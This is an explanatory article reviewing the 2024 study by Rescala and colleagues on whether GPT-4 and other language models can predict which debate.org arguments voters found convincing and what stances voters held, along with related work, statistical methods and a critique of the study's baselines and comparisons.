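# Can GPT-4 predict which arguments persuade people? The 2024 study by Rescala, Horta Ribeiro, Hu and West

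## What the study asked and how it was set up

*Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models, which are trained on text and produce text in reply to a prompt, can tell which arguments people find convincing. The strongest of the four models tested, OpenAI's GPT-4, picked the debater most voters had found more convincing about as often as a single voter did. The models also guessed what a described person thought before and after reading a debate about as well as paid human guessers did, and a trained combination of all four did better.

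Paula Rescala, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West worked at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, and Tiancheng Hu at the University of Cambridge. They posted the paper in March 2024 and published the final version that November at EMNLP, a computational linguistics conference. They were concerned about microtargeting, which means fitting a message to the traits of its reader. Propagandists did this long before language models existed, but a model could write a different version for each kind of reader at little cost, or search existing material for whatever would work best on a particular group.

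The direct way to measure that danger is to let a model argue with people and see whether they change their minds. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, where 900 participants each debated either a human or GPT-4. In some of the twelve conditions, the opponent also received personal details about the participant. Such an experiment measures one model under one set of instructions, so researchers have to recruit and pay participants again to test a new model or another prompt.

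Rescala and colleagues proposed a cheaper method than running experiments with new participants. They asked models to predict how people had judged existing debates. The recorded votes serve as an answer key, so anyone can repeat the test on a new model within hours. The method assumes, but does not test, that a model good at recognising persuasive text would also be good at persuading.

### The debate.org records

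The votes came from debate.org, a website that has since closed. Two users debated a claim in writing, one for it (Pro) and one against it (Con). Each had one turn per round, and most debates had at least three rounds. Other users could then read the exchange and vote.

Esin Durmus and Claire Cardie of Cornell University first collected the site's records for *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion* (2018), a study of how readers' beliefs affect persuasion. Their 2019 paper, *A Corpus for Modeling User and Language Effects in Argumentation*, describes a larger collection of 78,376 debates from October 2007 to November 2017, with 45,348 users and nearly 200,000 votes.

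Voters on debate.org filled in a form for each debate. They chose which debater had behaved better (1 point), written more correctly (1 point), used the more reliable sources (2 points) and made the more convincing arguments (3 points), and could mark a tie on any of these. The debater with more points won. Voters also recorded which side they agreed with before and after the debate. Rescala and colleagues asked the models to predict voters' answers about who made the more convincing arguments and which side they agreed with before and after the debate.

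The records also include user profiles, where users could give their birthday, gender, ethnicity, education, income, party, political ideology and religious ideology. They could also take positions on 48 "big issues", controversial topics chosen by the site's editors, such as abortion and the gold standard. Most people left much of this blank. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026), a later study of the same records, only 3,511 of 42,906 debaters had disclosed a preference for one of the two main American parties.

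From the big-issue answers in a full profile alone, Durmus and Cardie could tell self-described conservatives from self-described liberals 92.43% of the time. Always guessing the more common label would have been right 57.70% of the time. They also tried to predict which debater a voter would award more points in political debates between a liberal and a conservative. Predictions based on which debater shared the voter's ideology were right 80.40% of the time. The best set of features drawn from the language of the debate gave 59.60%, not far above the 50.91% from always picking the side that won more often. Voters could also see the debaters' profiles. Some of what looks like a judgment about arguments is therefore probably loyalty, and a model given only the text has no information about the voters' ideology.

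Researchers still use these records. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) uses reconstructed debate.org conversations to test how readily models adopt a user's position, and reports that they are more receptive to left-leaning users than to right-leaning ones. If models have the same bias when they judge a debate between strangers, some of their errors on political topics will favor the left-leaning side.

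### Selecting and trimming the debates

Of the 78,376 debates, Rescala and colleagues kept those filed under "Politics" that had at least two complete rounds, at least three votes and at least 300 tokens (the words and pieces of words in which models process text). They also required that neither debater had written over 25% more than the other. They then removed 199 debates that were trolling, belonged in another category or made no clear claim, which left 833.

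Users also wrote their own debate titles, which could leave the Pro side's position unclear. The title "Abortion", for example, doesn't show whether Pro supports or opposes abortion, so a model could interpret the arguments correctly and still give the wrong label. The researchers therefore wrote a proposition by hand for each debate. In their example, "Abortion" became "Abortion should be illegal", which makes Pro the side opposed to abortion.

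They call this set PoliProp. Its debates had drawn 7,797 votes. The authors applied a lenient filter, keeping the 4,871 votes cast by users who had filled in at least three of the eight demographic entries on their profiles.

The researchers also had to shorten some debates, because the smallest context window among the four models (the most text a model can take in at once) was 4,096 tokens. They removed whole rounds from the end until the debate fitted. This takes a turn from each debater, so it is fairer than cutting the text off at a fixed point, which would remove the most from the last speaker. But it means the models judged these debates without the final rebuttals, which the original voters could read before deciding.

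A smaller set, PoliIssues, covers the three most common topics: abortion, gay marriage and capital punishment. The authors report 121 debates with 751 votes, although their debate counts by topic (50, 51 and 31) add up to 132. Because many people voted on the same few topics, the authors could train a conventional statistical model for comparison. The set was also small enough that they could pay people to predict every vote. The main scores for the better-debater question come from PoliProp, and those for the two stance questions come from PoliIssues.

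### One vote, three questions

The instructions for the human guessers describe a woman who has a graduate degree, is Christian and progressive, and has no settled party. The proposition is "Gay marriage should be legal." She might be in favour both before and after the debate, but think the Con debater argued better.

The before question is what stance she held before reading the debate. The model receives the proposition and her demographic details, but no debate text. The prompt gives it the role of an expert in how demographics influence political opinions. It must predict whether she would most likely agree, disagree or be undecided, and reply with one word, "Pro", "Con" or "Tie". The correct answer is the stance she recorded on the site, here Pro. The main runs left out her positions on the big issues, but the researchers tried adding them in a separate check.

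For the after question, the model receives the proposition, the debate and the same personal details, and the prompt now gives it the role of an expert debate judge. It has to say which side this person would "most likely agree with". The correct answer is again Pro, because she recorded that stance after reading.

This question concerns a voter's stance after the debate, whether or not the debate changed it. Our voter was Pro before and after, so a model that answers "Pro" scores a point. A model could ignore the arguments, guess voters' politics from their profiles and still be right about everyone whose stance stayed the same. Only the answers for voters whose stance changed would show whether the model had recognised an argument that worked on them, and the score pools those voters with everyone else.

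For the better-debater question, the model gets the proposition and the debate, but no information about any individual voter, and decides which side argued more convincingly. The correct answer is the side preferred by the majority of all the people who voted on that debate. If four of seven voters preferred the Pro debater, Pro is correct, and a voter who preferred Con counts as wrong. Rescala and colleagues calculate the human score for this question by counting how often individual voters sided with the majority.

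The two stance prompts also told the model that today's date was the date of the debate and that it knew nothing of later events. This instruction cannot remove what a model learned in training, and debate.org had been public for years. The authors gave 100 excerpts to GPT-4 to test whether it would reproduce the debates, and it never reproduced a complete one. They acknowledge that the models may still have seen the material.

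### The models and the human guessers

The study tested four models, all from 2023 and since replaced by newer ones. Two were OpenAI's GPT-4 (gpt-4-0613) and GPT-3.5 (gpt-3.5-turbo-1106). The other two, Meta's Llama 2 70B (Llama-2-70b-chat) and Mistral's Mistral 7B (Mistral-7b-Instruct-v0.1), had downloadable weights. All four worked zero-shot, meaning from the prompt alone, with no training on examples of the task.

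The models did not always give a one-word answer as instructed. On PoliProp, the OpenAI models did so more than 99% of the time, while Llama 2 almost always wrote full sentences. The researchers therefore searched each reply for the first appearance of "Pro", "Con" or "Tie", which recovers most answers but can misread a sentence that mentions both sides before choosing one. Some replies contained no answer, typically stating that more information was needed. Mistral did worst on the after question, where the search found an answer in only 81.48% of its replies. Since a missing answer cannot be correct, Mistral's accuracy on that question could not have exceeded 81.48%.

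To get a human comparison for the stance questions, Rescala and colleagues hired crowdworkers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, between December 2023 and March 2024. The workers had to be adults in the United States with the platform's "master's" qualification. They earned $2.25 for a task that took a median of 11 minutes, or about $12 an hour. They had to justify every answer in writing, and the researchers read the justifications and judged them to be of high quality. One worker, for instance, reasoned that Democrats tend to support gay rights, as do women and white people to a lesser extent.

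Like the models, these workers guessed a stranger's opinions from a short list of traits. Their score therefore doesn't measure how well people know their own opinions or can guess a friend's. It is also based on a single guess per vote, without combining several workers' answers.

People and models also received slightly different instructions. The workers guessed the voter's stance before the debate, then read the debate and guessed the voter's stance after it. They were told to repeat their first answer unless they thought the debate had had an effect. The models' prompt for the second question doesn't mention an earlier stance or that the voter has read the debate, so the models were in effect matching a person to a side rather than considering whether the person's stance had changed, as the workers were.

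### How the answers were scored

The main measure is accuracy, the share of answers that match the key. With three possible answers, random guessing scores 33.3% on average, however the true answers are distributed. Someone who always gave the most common answer would score the share of voters who gave it, which is at least a third and may be much higher. Rescala and colleagues list no such baseline for the stance questions, so comparing a score of 40% with 33.3% alone overstates the skill involved.

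Each accuracy comes with a 95% confidence interval, a range that reflects how much the score might have changed with a different random sample of votes. The researchers computed it by bootstrapping, which means drawing a new sample of the same size from the scored answers, allowing repeats, and recalculating the accuracy. They did this many times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. On the 751 votes of PoliIssues, the interval typically extends about three and a half points either side of the score, so a lead of a point or two is weak evidence of a real difference.

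Two models can have the same accuracy and still be right about different people. To check for this, the authors used Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, the share of cases in which both raters give the same answer. The expected agreement, p_e, is the share in which they would match if each gave its answers at random but in the same proportions as before. It is calculated by multiplying the two raters' shares for each answer and adding up the products. If two models each answer Pro half the time, Con 40% of the time and Tie 10% of the time, their expected agreement is 0.25 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.42. If they agree in 60% of cases, kappa is (0.60 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.42), or about 0.31. A kappa of 1 means full agreement and 0 means no more than chance, so two models that agree in most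 cases may still have a low kappa if much of that agreement is expected by chance.

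## Judging which debater argued better

On the 833 debates of PoliProp, GPT-4 named the side that most voters found more convincing 60.50% of the time. Individual voters sided with the majority 60.69% of the time, so the two were level. The other three models were far behind, as the scores from Rescala and colleagues show:

| Judge | Accuracy (%) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Individual voters | 60.69 | 59.56 to 61.79 |
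| GPT-4 | 60.50 | 57.26 to 63.87 |
| GPT-3.5 | 42.74 | 39.38 to 46.10 |
| Mistral 7B | 37.69 | 32.89 to 39.26 |
| Random guessing | 33.33 | |
| Llama 2 70B | 24.91 | 20.65 to 26.53 |

The models' intervals are wider than the voters' because each model gave one answer per debate, while the voters' figure is based on thousands of votes.

Llama 2's score needs explaining, because random guessing would get a third of the answers right. The model may have often given an answer that was rarely correct. It also never gave the required one-word answer to this question, so the researchers' keyword search may have misclassified some of its replies.

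### What the voters' score measures

The 60.69% comes from debate.org users, not from the crowdworkers who supplied the human scores on the stance questions. After their two stance guesses, the crowdworkers were also asked to disregard their own views and choose the debater with the more convincing arguments. One worker criticised the Con side for weak slippery-slope reasoning and poor engagement with Pro's replies. But the results table omits the crowdworkers' accuracy on this question. It would have been the closer comparison because the crowdworkers, like the models, were outsiders judging a text, whereas many of the site's voters probably favoured the debater who shared their politics.

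The paper also describes the voters' score in two inconsistent ways. The list of benchmarks defines it as the percentage of users who agreed with the majority result, which includes each user's own vote. The results section describes it as the agreement of an individual vote with only the other votes in the debate.

Whether a voter's own vote counts toward the majority makes a large difference in a small debate. Suppose three people vote Pro, Pro and Con. If every vote counts, the majority is Pro and two of the three voters match it. If each voter's own vote is left out, each Pro voter is compared with one Pro and one Con vote, which is a split, and the Con voter is compared with two Pro votes. If a split counts as no match, none of the three voters matches, so the same votes give 67% under one description and 0% under the other. The difference shrinks as more people vote, but PoliProp's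 4,871 votes come to only about six per debate.

GPT-4 did not vote, so it had no influence on the correct answer. If each voter's own vote counted toward that answer, 60.69% overstates the voters' accuracy, and GPT-4 probably did better than a new voter would have. If their own votes did not count, the voters had a slightly harder test than GPT-4, because removing a vote creates more splits. In both cases, the figure measures how far voters agreed with each other. It is not an upper limit on a judge's score, since a judge who always predicted the majority would get 100%.

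### Missing answers

Llama 2 and Mistral didn't always give a usable answer. On this question, the search found one in 95.08% of Llama 2's replies and 95.55% of Mistral's. The paper calls these percentages the highest accuracy each model could achieve, which is true only if missing answers count as wrong. Judging by the published scores, the researchers seem to have left missing answers out of the calculation instead.

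A bootstrap interval should usually extend about equally far on either side of the score, as it does for the two OpenAI models. Mistral's score is 37.69%, but the midpoint of its interval is 36.1%. Multiplying the score by the share of replies that contained an answer (0.9555) gives 36.0%, almost exactly the midpoint. For Llama 2, the same calculation gives 23.7%, and the midpoint is 23.6%. The scores therefore probably leave out unanswered debates, while the intervals count them as errors.

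This is an inference from the tables, since Rescala and colleagues do not describe such a step. Counting missing answers as wrong would lower the accuracy of Mistral and Llama 2 by less than two points here and would not change the order of the models. The effect is larger on the after question, where more of Mistral's replies lacked an answer. Mistral's reported accuracy on that question, 42.28%, lies outside its interval of 32.06% to 38.28%.

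### The same site, with only clear winners

GPT-4 did much better in another test using debates from debate.org. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (Liu, Liu and He, 2024) tested models on 1,500 debates of three to five rounds on varied topics. The models had to name the winner of each debate, and the test included only debates in which one side led by at least three votes on who had argued more convincingly. GPT-4 was right 86.22% of the time, GPT-3.5 82.04% and Llama 2 70B 65.69%. Llama 2 did no better than always picking the debater who spoke last, which was right 67.53% of the time on a larger set of 6,058 debates.

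To compare GPT-4 with humans, two of the researchers each judged 75 debates and got 77.33% and 78.67% of them right. GPT-4 got 84.00% of the same debates right, a difference of four or five debates, which is too small to show that GPT-4 is the better judge.

GPT-3.5 allows the most direct comparison between the two studies because both used the same version of it. Its accuracy was 42.74% in the study that included ties and 82.04% in the one that removed them. Part of the difference is due to chance, since a random guess is right a third of the time with three possible answers and half the time with two. Removing ties also helps any model that seldom answers "Tie", since such a model gets nearly every tied debate wrong. Close votes are also hard to predict. When a debate ends four votes to three, one more voter could have made it a tie, so even an excellent judge will often miss the recorded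 result.

GPT-4's 86% and 60% could come from much the same ability. Suppose, with invented shares, that 40% of debates have a clear winner, 40% are close and 20% are ties. A model that is right about 86% of the clear debates and 55% of the close ones, and never answers "Tie", would score 0.40 × 86 + 0.40 × 55 = 56% overall. GPT-3.5's drop is harder to explain this way, because it would still score 53% if it were right about 82% of the clear debates and guessed at random on the close ones. Perhaps it answered "Tie" too often, or the other study's prompt suited it badly.

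The debates used by Liu and colleagues also show why 33.3% is a weak baseline. Con won 63.1% of the three-round debates, 55.1% of the four-round debates and 62.1% of the five-round debates. If Con also won 60% of the decided debates in PoliProp, and a fifth of all debates were ties, always answering "Con" would score 48%, more than GPT-3.5 did. The true figure may be lower, since neither side had much of an advantage in the political debates that Durmus and Cardie studied.

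### Labels, order and the last word

GPT-4's score varied considerably with the names given to the two sides. In tests by Liu and colleagues, it scored 86.22% when the sides were called "1" and "-1", 85.11% with "P" and "C", 84.49% with "A" and "B", and 79.72% with "Pro" and "Con". Their headline figure is therefore the highest of four. Rescala and colleagues used "Pro" and "Con", the labels that produced the lowest score. Other labels might have raised the 60.50% GPT-4 scored in their study, although the two studies used different versions of the model.

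GPT-3.5 was more sensitive to changes in the prompt. With "1" and "-1", its accuracy fell to 72.08%. When the prompt asked for the loser instead of the winner, its accuracy was 37.72%, worse than a coin toss, while GPT-4's was 80.94%.

To study biases separately from skill, Liu and colleagues put together 1,300 debates in which each side won equally often and spoke last equally often. Both models tended to favour whichever side the instructions named second. When the labels were "A" and "B", GPT-4's verdicts changed if Con was always named second instead of the order being shuffled: 54 debates switched from Pro to Con and only 6 from Con to Pro.

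Both models also favoured the debater who spoke last. An unbiased judge would have chosen that debater about half the time in this balanced set. With the same labels, GPT-3.5 did so in 64% of debates and GPT-4 in 55%. On the site as a whole, the last speaker won about two-thirds of the clear contests, so this bias raises a model's accuracy there. Voters may share the bias, or speaking last may be a real advantage because nobody can reply. Either way, some of a model's agreement with voters can come from favouring whoever spoke last.

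### Whether the models had seen the debates

Some of the agreement could also come from memorization, since the debates were online for years before the developers trained these models. If a page in the training data showed the votes along with the debate, a model could have learned something about who won.

The researchers' check with 100 debate excerpts tests only for word-for-word recall. A model that cannot reproduce a debate might still have learned a weak association between its text and its result. But a model that had memorised most of the results would have scored far above 60%, so memorisation on that scale is unlikely. Researchers usually settle this question by testing a model on material written after its training data ends. Debate.org has closed, so they would need debates from another source.

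### Newer models and other collections of arguments

Change My View, a forum on Reddit, provides a stricter test of persuasion than a vote. Users post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and publicly mark any reply that changed their mind. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 807 pairs of similar replies, each pair from a single discussion. Only one reply in each pair had changed the poster's mind, and the models had to identify it, where guessing would be right half the time.

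The researchers first showed the models both replies together, but the models tended to choose the second one regardless of its content. The researchers therefore had the models rate each reply separately from 1 to 10 and compared the ratings. Given only the replies, the models were right 54–57% of the time. Adding the original post raised this to 59–62%.

In the proposed method, a model rates the reply on six persuasion strategies, one at a time, such as attacking someone's reputation, oversimplifying, or justifying a claim. A small neural network, trained on 2,746 other pairs, then predicts the winner from these ratings. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 65% and was highest, at 64.53%, with OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model that reasons at length before answering. With 807 pairs, the margin of error is about three points, so many of the differences between methods could be due to chance.

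These scores are far below GPT-4's 86% on clear debate.org winners, even though some of the models are newer. Much of the gap is probably because a majority vote on debate.org averages out individual quirks, while the correct answer on Change My View depends on one person's reaction. The model has no information about that person beyond what they posted. Propagandists who want to target individuals would also have to predict how one person will react, which is harder than predicting a majority vote.

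Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, set a task closer to the original better-debater question. They gave 12 models with downloadable weights 13,952 pairs of short arguments on 20 topics and asked which argument was better, allowing ties. The models judged each pair separately on logic, on power to persuade an audience, and on how far each argument helped to resolve the disagreement. The best model, a Llama with 70 billion parameters that saw three solved examples before each question, agreed with the human judgment 52.93% of the time. Always giving the most common human answer would have matched 46.87% of the time, and answering at random 35.83%. Only one crowdworker had judged each pair, so some of the mismatch between the models and the human judgments probably reflects that person's taste.

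The study calls this agreement moderate, based on a Cohen's kappa of 0.493. But its random baseline has a kappa of 0.286, and random answers should score about 0, so the reported values are not on the usual scale. If the model rarely answered "Tie", it would agree with the crowdworkers about 40% to 47% of the time by chance, and the standard formula would give a kappa of roughly 0.1 to 0.2.

Ocampo and colleagues also turned the pairwise choices into rankings with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each argument a strength γ such that argument i beats argument j with probability γ_i / (γ_i + γ_j). The best model's ranking had a correlation of 0.477 with the human ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Accuracy alone can be misleading. When given solved examples, the smaller Olmo2-7B agreed with people on 44.51% of pairs, but its ranking had a correlation of −0.10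 with theirs. It chose "B" too often, and since "B" was the human answer in about 40% of pairs, it matched many of them without telling good arguments from bad. GPT-3.5's 42.74% accuracy on PoliProp could reflect a similar bias.

More recent models don't agree much with each other either. *GRASP* (Misra, Orvieto and colleagues, 2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.2 Chat, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, to rank all the arguments in a debate by strength. On average, two models put about a third of the argument pairs in opposite orders. In a debate about police searches, Llama 4 Scout ranked one argument fifth and GPT-5.2 Chat ranked it twentieth. The arguments were machine-written and the main test had no human judgments to compare the rankings with, so it measures consistency rather than accuracy, although models that disagree this much cannot all be close to the same human ranking.

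The researchers got more consistent rankings by asking the narrower question of how strongly one argument attacks another. A formula then lowers an argument's score for each attack on it and raises the score when other arguments attack its attackers. With this method, two models disagreed on the order of only 19% of pairs. However, the scores had little or no correlation with human ratings of how convincing the arguments were. Misra and colleagues expected this, because their formula measures how well an argument is defended within a debate, and people can find a poorly defended argument convincing.

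## Predicting a reader's stance, with one model and with several

GPT-4 had a harder time predicting one person's opinion than a majority verdict. On the 751 votes of PoliIssues, it correctly predicted the voter's stance before the debate 42.82% of the time and the stance after it 44.38% of the time. Crowdworkers managed 39.32% and 39.86%. The table gives all the scores that Rescala and colleagues report for the two stance questions:

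| Predictor | Before (%) | 95% interval | After (%) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (trained on profiles) | 55.34 | 50.45 to 60.22 | not tested | |
| Four models stacked | 45.91 | 40.02 to 51.81 | 46.86 | 41.17 to 52.55 |
| GPT-4 | 42.82 | 39.59 to 46.53 | 44.38 | 40.91 to 47.73 |
| GPT-3.5 | 41.73 | 38.52 to 44.98 | 38.97 | 35.41 to 42.11 |
| Llama 2 70B | 41.56 | 38.16 to 45.10 | 41.24 | 37.20 to 44.02 |
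| Mistral 7B | 41.39 | 38.40 to 44.86 | 42.28 | 32.06 to 38.28 |
| Crowdworkers | 39.32 | 35.89 to 42.88 | 39.86 | 36.44 to 43.42 |
| Random guessing | 33.33 | | 33.33 | |

All of the single models and the crowdworkers were close to chance. On the question about readers' stances before the debate, random guessing would get about 250 of the 751 votes right. The crowdworkers got about 295 and GPT-4 about 322, a difference within the margin of error.

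GPT-4 and the crowdworkers may not even have beaten always giving the most common answer, for which the paper reports no score. If 45% of the voters were Pro before the debate, answering "Pro" all 751 times would have scored higher than both.

The paper's introduction gives 42.27% for Mistral and 39.86% for crowdworkers as results for the "before" question. In the results table, these are the "after" scores (with Mistral's at 42.28%), so the introduction probably has the wrong label.

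### How much a profile can reveal

To test a conventional method on the before question, the researchers trained XGBoost, a program that builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. They trained one model for each of the three topics, using voters' demographic details and their positions on the big issues.

They tested it by 20-fold cross-validation, splitting the votes into 20 parts, training on 19, testing on the one left out, and repeating until each part had been the test set once. The average accuracy is reported as 58.25% (interval 54.02 to 62.47) in the paper's text and 55.34% in its table. Each figure lies in the middle of its own interval, so they probably come from two separate runs. Both are at least 12 points above GPT-4's accuracy.

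Rescala and colleagues take this as evidence that the profiles hold information the language models failed to use. That is probably true, but XGBoost also had the advantage of training on other voters' recorded stances on the same topic. If most of the site's users opposed capital punishment, XGBoost could learn to predict opposition for anyone whose profile gave no clue. GPT-4 had no information about how debate.org users tended to answer. Without a score for always guessing the most common answer on each topic, we can't tell how much of the 55–58% came from the profiles.

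Some profiles may also have contained the answer. The 48 big issues include abortion, gay marriage and the death penalty, which are also the three debate topics. A voter who opposed abortion in their profile would usually support the proposition "Abortion should be illegal". The paper does not mention removing the debated topic from the profile before training. If it stayed in, XGBoost could sometimes copy a stance instead of inferring it from other traits. Unless people's votes often contradicted their profiles, it can't have done so for most voters, because copying would have given a much higher score than 58%.

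A third possible advantage is that some people may have voted in several debates on one topic. If their votes were split between the training and test sets, XGBoost could match a test profile to one in its training data that was labelled with the person's answer. The paper does not mention keeping each person's votes in the same set, which would prevent this.

### Adding big issues and reasoning

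In the main runs, the language models received only the demographic details, so XGBoost also had more to work with. The researchers therefore repeated the before question with the big issues added to the prompt, with an instruction to reason step by step before answering, and with both. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Model | Demographics only | With reasoning | With big issues | With both |
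|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 42.70 | 43.30 | 42.46 | 45.03 |
| GPT-3.5 | 42.94 | 39.45 | 41.80 | 37.80 |
| Llama 2 70B | 41.30 | 40.05 | 38.92 | 37.38 |
| Mistral 7B | 40.67 | 41.83 | 40.60 | 40.91 |

The first column repeats the main test. Its scores differ from the earlier ones by up to 1.2 points, which gives a rough idea of how much scores vary when the same model answers again.

Rescala and colleagues conclude that the results are not sensitive to these changes. GPT-4's largest change was a gain of 2.3 points, which could be chance. But GPT-3.5 matched GPT-4 on the plain prompt and scored seven points below it with both additions. Perhaps only the stronger model could use a long list of opinions, but selecting the widest gap in a table of 16 scores makes the difference look more certain than it is.

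The big issues alone did not improve GPT-4's predictions, which is odd because Durmus and Cardie could tell conservatives from liberals with over 92% accuracy from full sets of these answers. GPT-4's predictions would surely also have improved if the profiles had listed voters' positions on the debated topic. Most likely, either most voters had left these entries blank or the researchers had removed the debated topic. In either case, GPT-4 with big issues was given much the same facts about each voter as XGBoost and still scored at least 12 points lower. It mainly lacked examples of how other voters on the site had answered.

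### Whether traits predict opinions at all

Rescala and colleagues also considered whether the scores were low because demographic details and positions on big issues have little to do with the stances in question. They took this idea from *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024); Tiancheng Hu is an author of both papers. They rejected it because XGBoost did much better with the same kind of information.

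The results of the earlier paper are another reason to reject it. Hu and Collier used regression to measure how well personal traits explained the variation in people's answers. In ten datasets where people rated texts for qualities such as toxicity, politeness or irony, traits explained at most 10.6% of the variation. But in a 2012 survey of American voters, traits explained 71.9% of the variation in the vote for president. The weak effect was therefore a finding about rating texts, and a stance on abortion is more like a vote than a politeness rating. However, the voter survey also recorded people's attitudes and habits, so its profiles are richer than a list of demographics.

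Hu and Collier also tested how well language models use such profiles. They took 600 survey respondents and 21 questions and asked models to answer as each respondent. Some of the questions were easy to predict from traits and others were hard. The models did best on the questions where traits explained the most variation in answers. When traits explained less than a tenth of it, the models' predictions were often useless. One of the best models, Tulu 2 with 70 billion parameters, captured 81% of the variation that a regression trained on the real answers could explain.

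No model did better than the regression, which the authors regard as a weak baseline because it ignores how traits combine. XGBoost's lead over GPT-4 therefore fits a wider pattern in which a simple model with examples beats a language model without them. One explanation they offer is that language models tend to treat a group as if all its members thought alike. Such a model would predict the same stance on gay marriage for every progressive Christian woman and be wrong about those who hold a different one.

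### How stacking works

The four language models had nearly the same accuracy on the before question but often gave different answers for the same voter. The researchers therefore tried stacking, which trains a small supervised model to combine the answers of several models.

For one voter, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 might answer "Pro", Llama 2 "Con" and Mistral "Tie". These four answers go into a logistic regression, which receives neither the profile nor the debate. In its standard form for three outcomes, the regression first calculates a total for each possible stance k:

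s_k = b_k + w_k(GPT-4's answer) + w_k(GPT-3.5's answer) + w_k(Llama 2's answer) + w_k(Mistral's answer)

Each w is a weight for one model giving one answer, and b_k is a starting value that reflects how common stance k is. The totals then become probabilities:

P(k) = exp(s_k) / [exp(s_Pro) + exp(s_Con) + exp(s_Tie)]

The prediction is the stance with the highest probability. The regression learns its weights from votes with known correct answers. The researchers again used 20-fold cross-validation, so in each round the regression learned from about 713 votes and predicted the other 38 or so.

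The regression's weights let it do more than take a majority vote. If Mistral often answered "Tie" for voters who were Pro, the regression would treat a "Tie" from Mistral as evidence for Pro. It can also give little weight to a model whose answers are mostly noise.

Combining the models' predictions works best when the models make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question and their errors are independent, the majority is right 64.8% of the time. The majority is still right only 60% of the time if all three make the same errors.

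Rescala and colleagues used Cohen's kappa to measure agreement between models on the before question. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 agreed most, with a kappa of 0.27. Llama 2 had a kappa of 0.13 with each of them, and Mistral had only 0.05 to 0.06 with any other model. The researchers found the low agreement surprising because the models' written reasoning rested on similar assumptions about people.

But we should expect low agreement between models that predict poorly. If two models are each right 42% of the time, make independent errors, and use the three answers equally often, they will both be right in 18% of cases and give the same wrong answer in 17%. That is 35% agreement, compared with 33% by chance, or a kappa of about 0.02. A low kappa could therefore come from four models that each have a little information and otherwise answer at random, so it doesn't show that each model predicts a different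 kind of voter well.

### What the combination gained

Stacking raised accuracy to 45.91% on the before question and 46.86% on the after question. On the better-debater question it reached 61.94% (interval 58.54 to 65.34), which is 1.4 points above GPT-4 and 1.3 above the individual voters. Both differences are well within the margin of error.

The stack's gains over GPT-4 on the stance questions, 3.1 and 2.5 points, are also uncertain because the stack's intervals extend nearly six points either way. GPT-4 alone reached 45.03% on the before question when it was given the big issues and reasoned before answering, less than a point below the stack.

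Some of the gain may come from the starting values b_k. If all four models' answers were useless, the regression would predict the most common stance for everyone, so the stack should rarely do much worse than that strategy. This gives a rough estimate of the missing baseline. If one regression covered all three topics, probably not many more than 46% of voters held the most common stance before the debate. The share could well have been 44%. In that case, the four models' answers added about two points to the regression's accuracy, and GPT-4 on its own was less accurate than predicting the most common stance for everyone.

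### Whether the combination beats people

Rescala and colleagues state in their abstract that combining the models surpasses human performance, and they report that the stack was significantly more accurate than the crowdworkers on both stance questions (p < 0.05). If the stack and the crowdworkers were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time.

The evidence that the stack outperforms the crowdworkers is borderline. Their intervals overlap on both questions. On the before question, the crowdworkers' interval runs up to 42.88% and the stack's starts at 40.02%. Two scores can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap, so I calculated p-values from the published intervals, treating the scores as independent. They are about 0.06 for the before question and 0.04 for the after question. A test that compared the two on each vote could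 give lower values, but the paper does not name the test it used.

A larger problem is that the stack was trained on correct answers, while the crowdworkers saw none. In each round, the regression was fitted to about 713 votes from the same site on the same three topics. The crowdworkers could not learn that debate.org users leaned one way on abortion, or that a certain kind of profile often misled them. They might have done better too if they had been given a few dozen solved examples.

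The comparison also sets four models' guesses against one crowdworker's guess. The researchers could have run the same kind of regression on that one guess, which would have corrected for the workers' habits and accounted for the site's most common stance. A fairer test would collect four people's guesses for each vote and stack them in the same way. If people make different mistakes from one another, as the models did, their combined score would rise too.

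The result therefore supports a narrower claim than the abstract makes, namely that four models together with several hundred solved examples were probably somewhat better than one untrained person guessing once.

### Newer models on the same site

Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues (2025) later used Debate.org records for a larger test of stance prediction in *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs*. They tested nine models with downloadable weights and 3 to 14 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Microsoft's Phi-4. The models had to predict whether a user agreed or disagreed with a debate title, with no option for undecided users. The models reasoned before answering but did not see the debate.

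The researchers sorted each user's stances by time. They used the oldest 80% as background information and the newest 20% as the test set, which contained 26,852 stances from 5,775 users. They removed any earlier stance that was too similar to the one being tested, so the models could not just copy it. Each model then made predictions with no information about the user, with demographics only, with earlier stances only, and with both.

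The main score was macro F1. For each answer, the calculation starts from precision (how often the model was right when it gave that answer) and recall (how many of the people who really held that view it found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 for "agree" and the F1 for "disagree". If 60% of people agree and a model always answers "agree", its accuracy is 60%. Its F1 is 75% for "agree" and 0% for "disagree", so its macro F1 is 37.5%. Macro F1 avoids the problem caused by the missing baseline in the 2024 study, because a model can't score well by always giving the more common answer.

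Malone and colleagues report these macro F1 scores in percent. The majority vote takes the answer that most of the nine models gave:

| Information about the user | Average model | Majority vote | Phi-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5 | 52.0 | 52.5 |
| Demographics | 56.0 | 59.0 | 60.0 |
| Earlier stances | 56.5 | 60.7 | 62.0 |
| Both | 57.8 | 61.7 | 63.5 |

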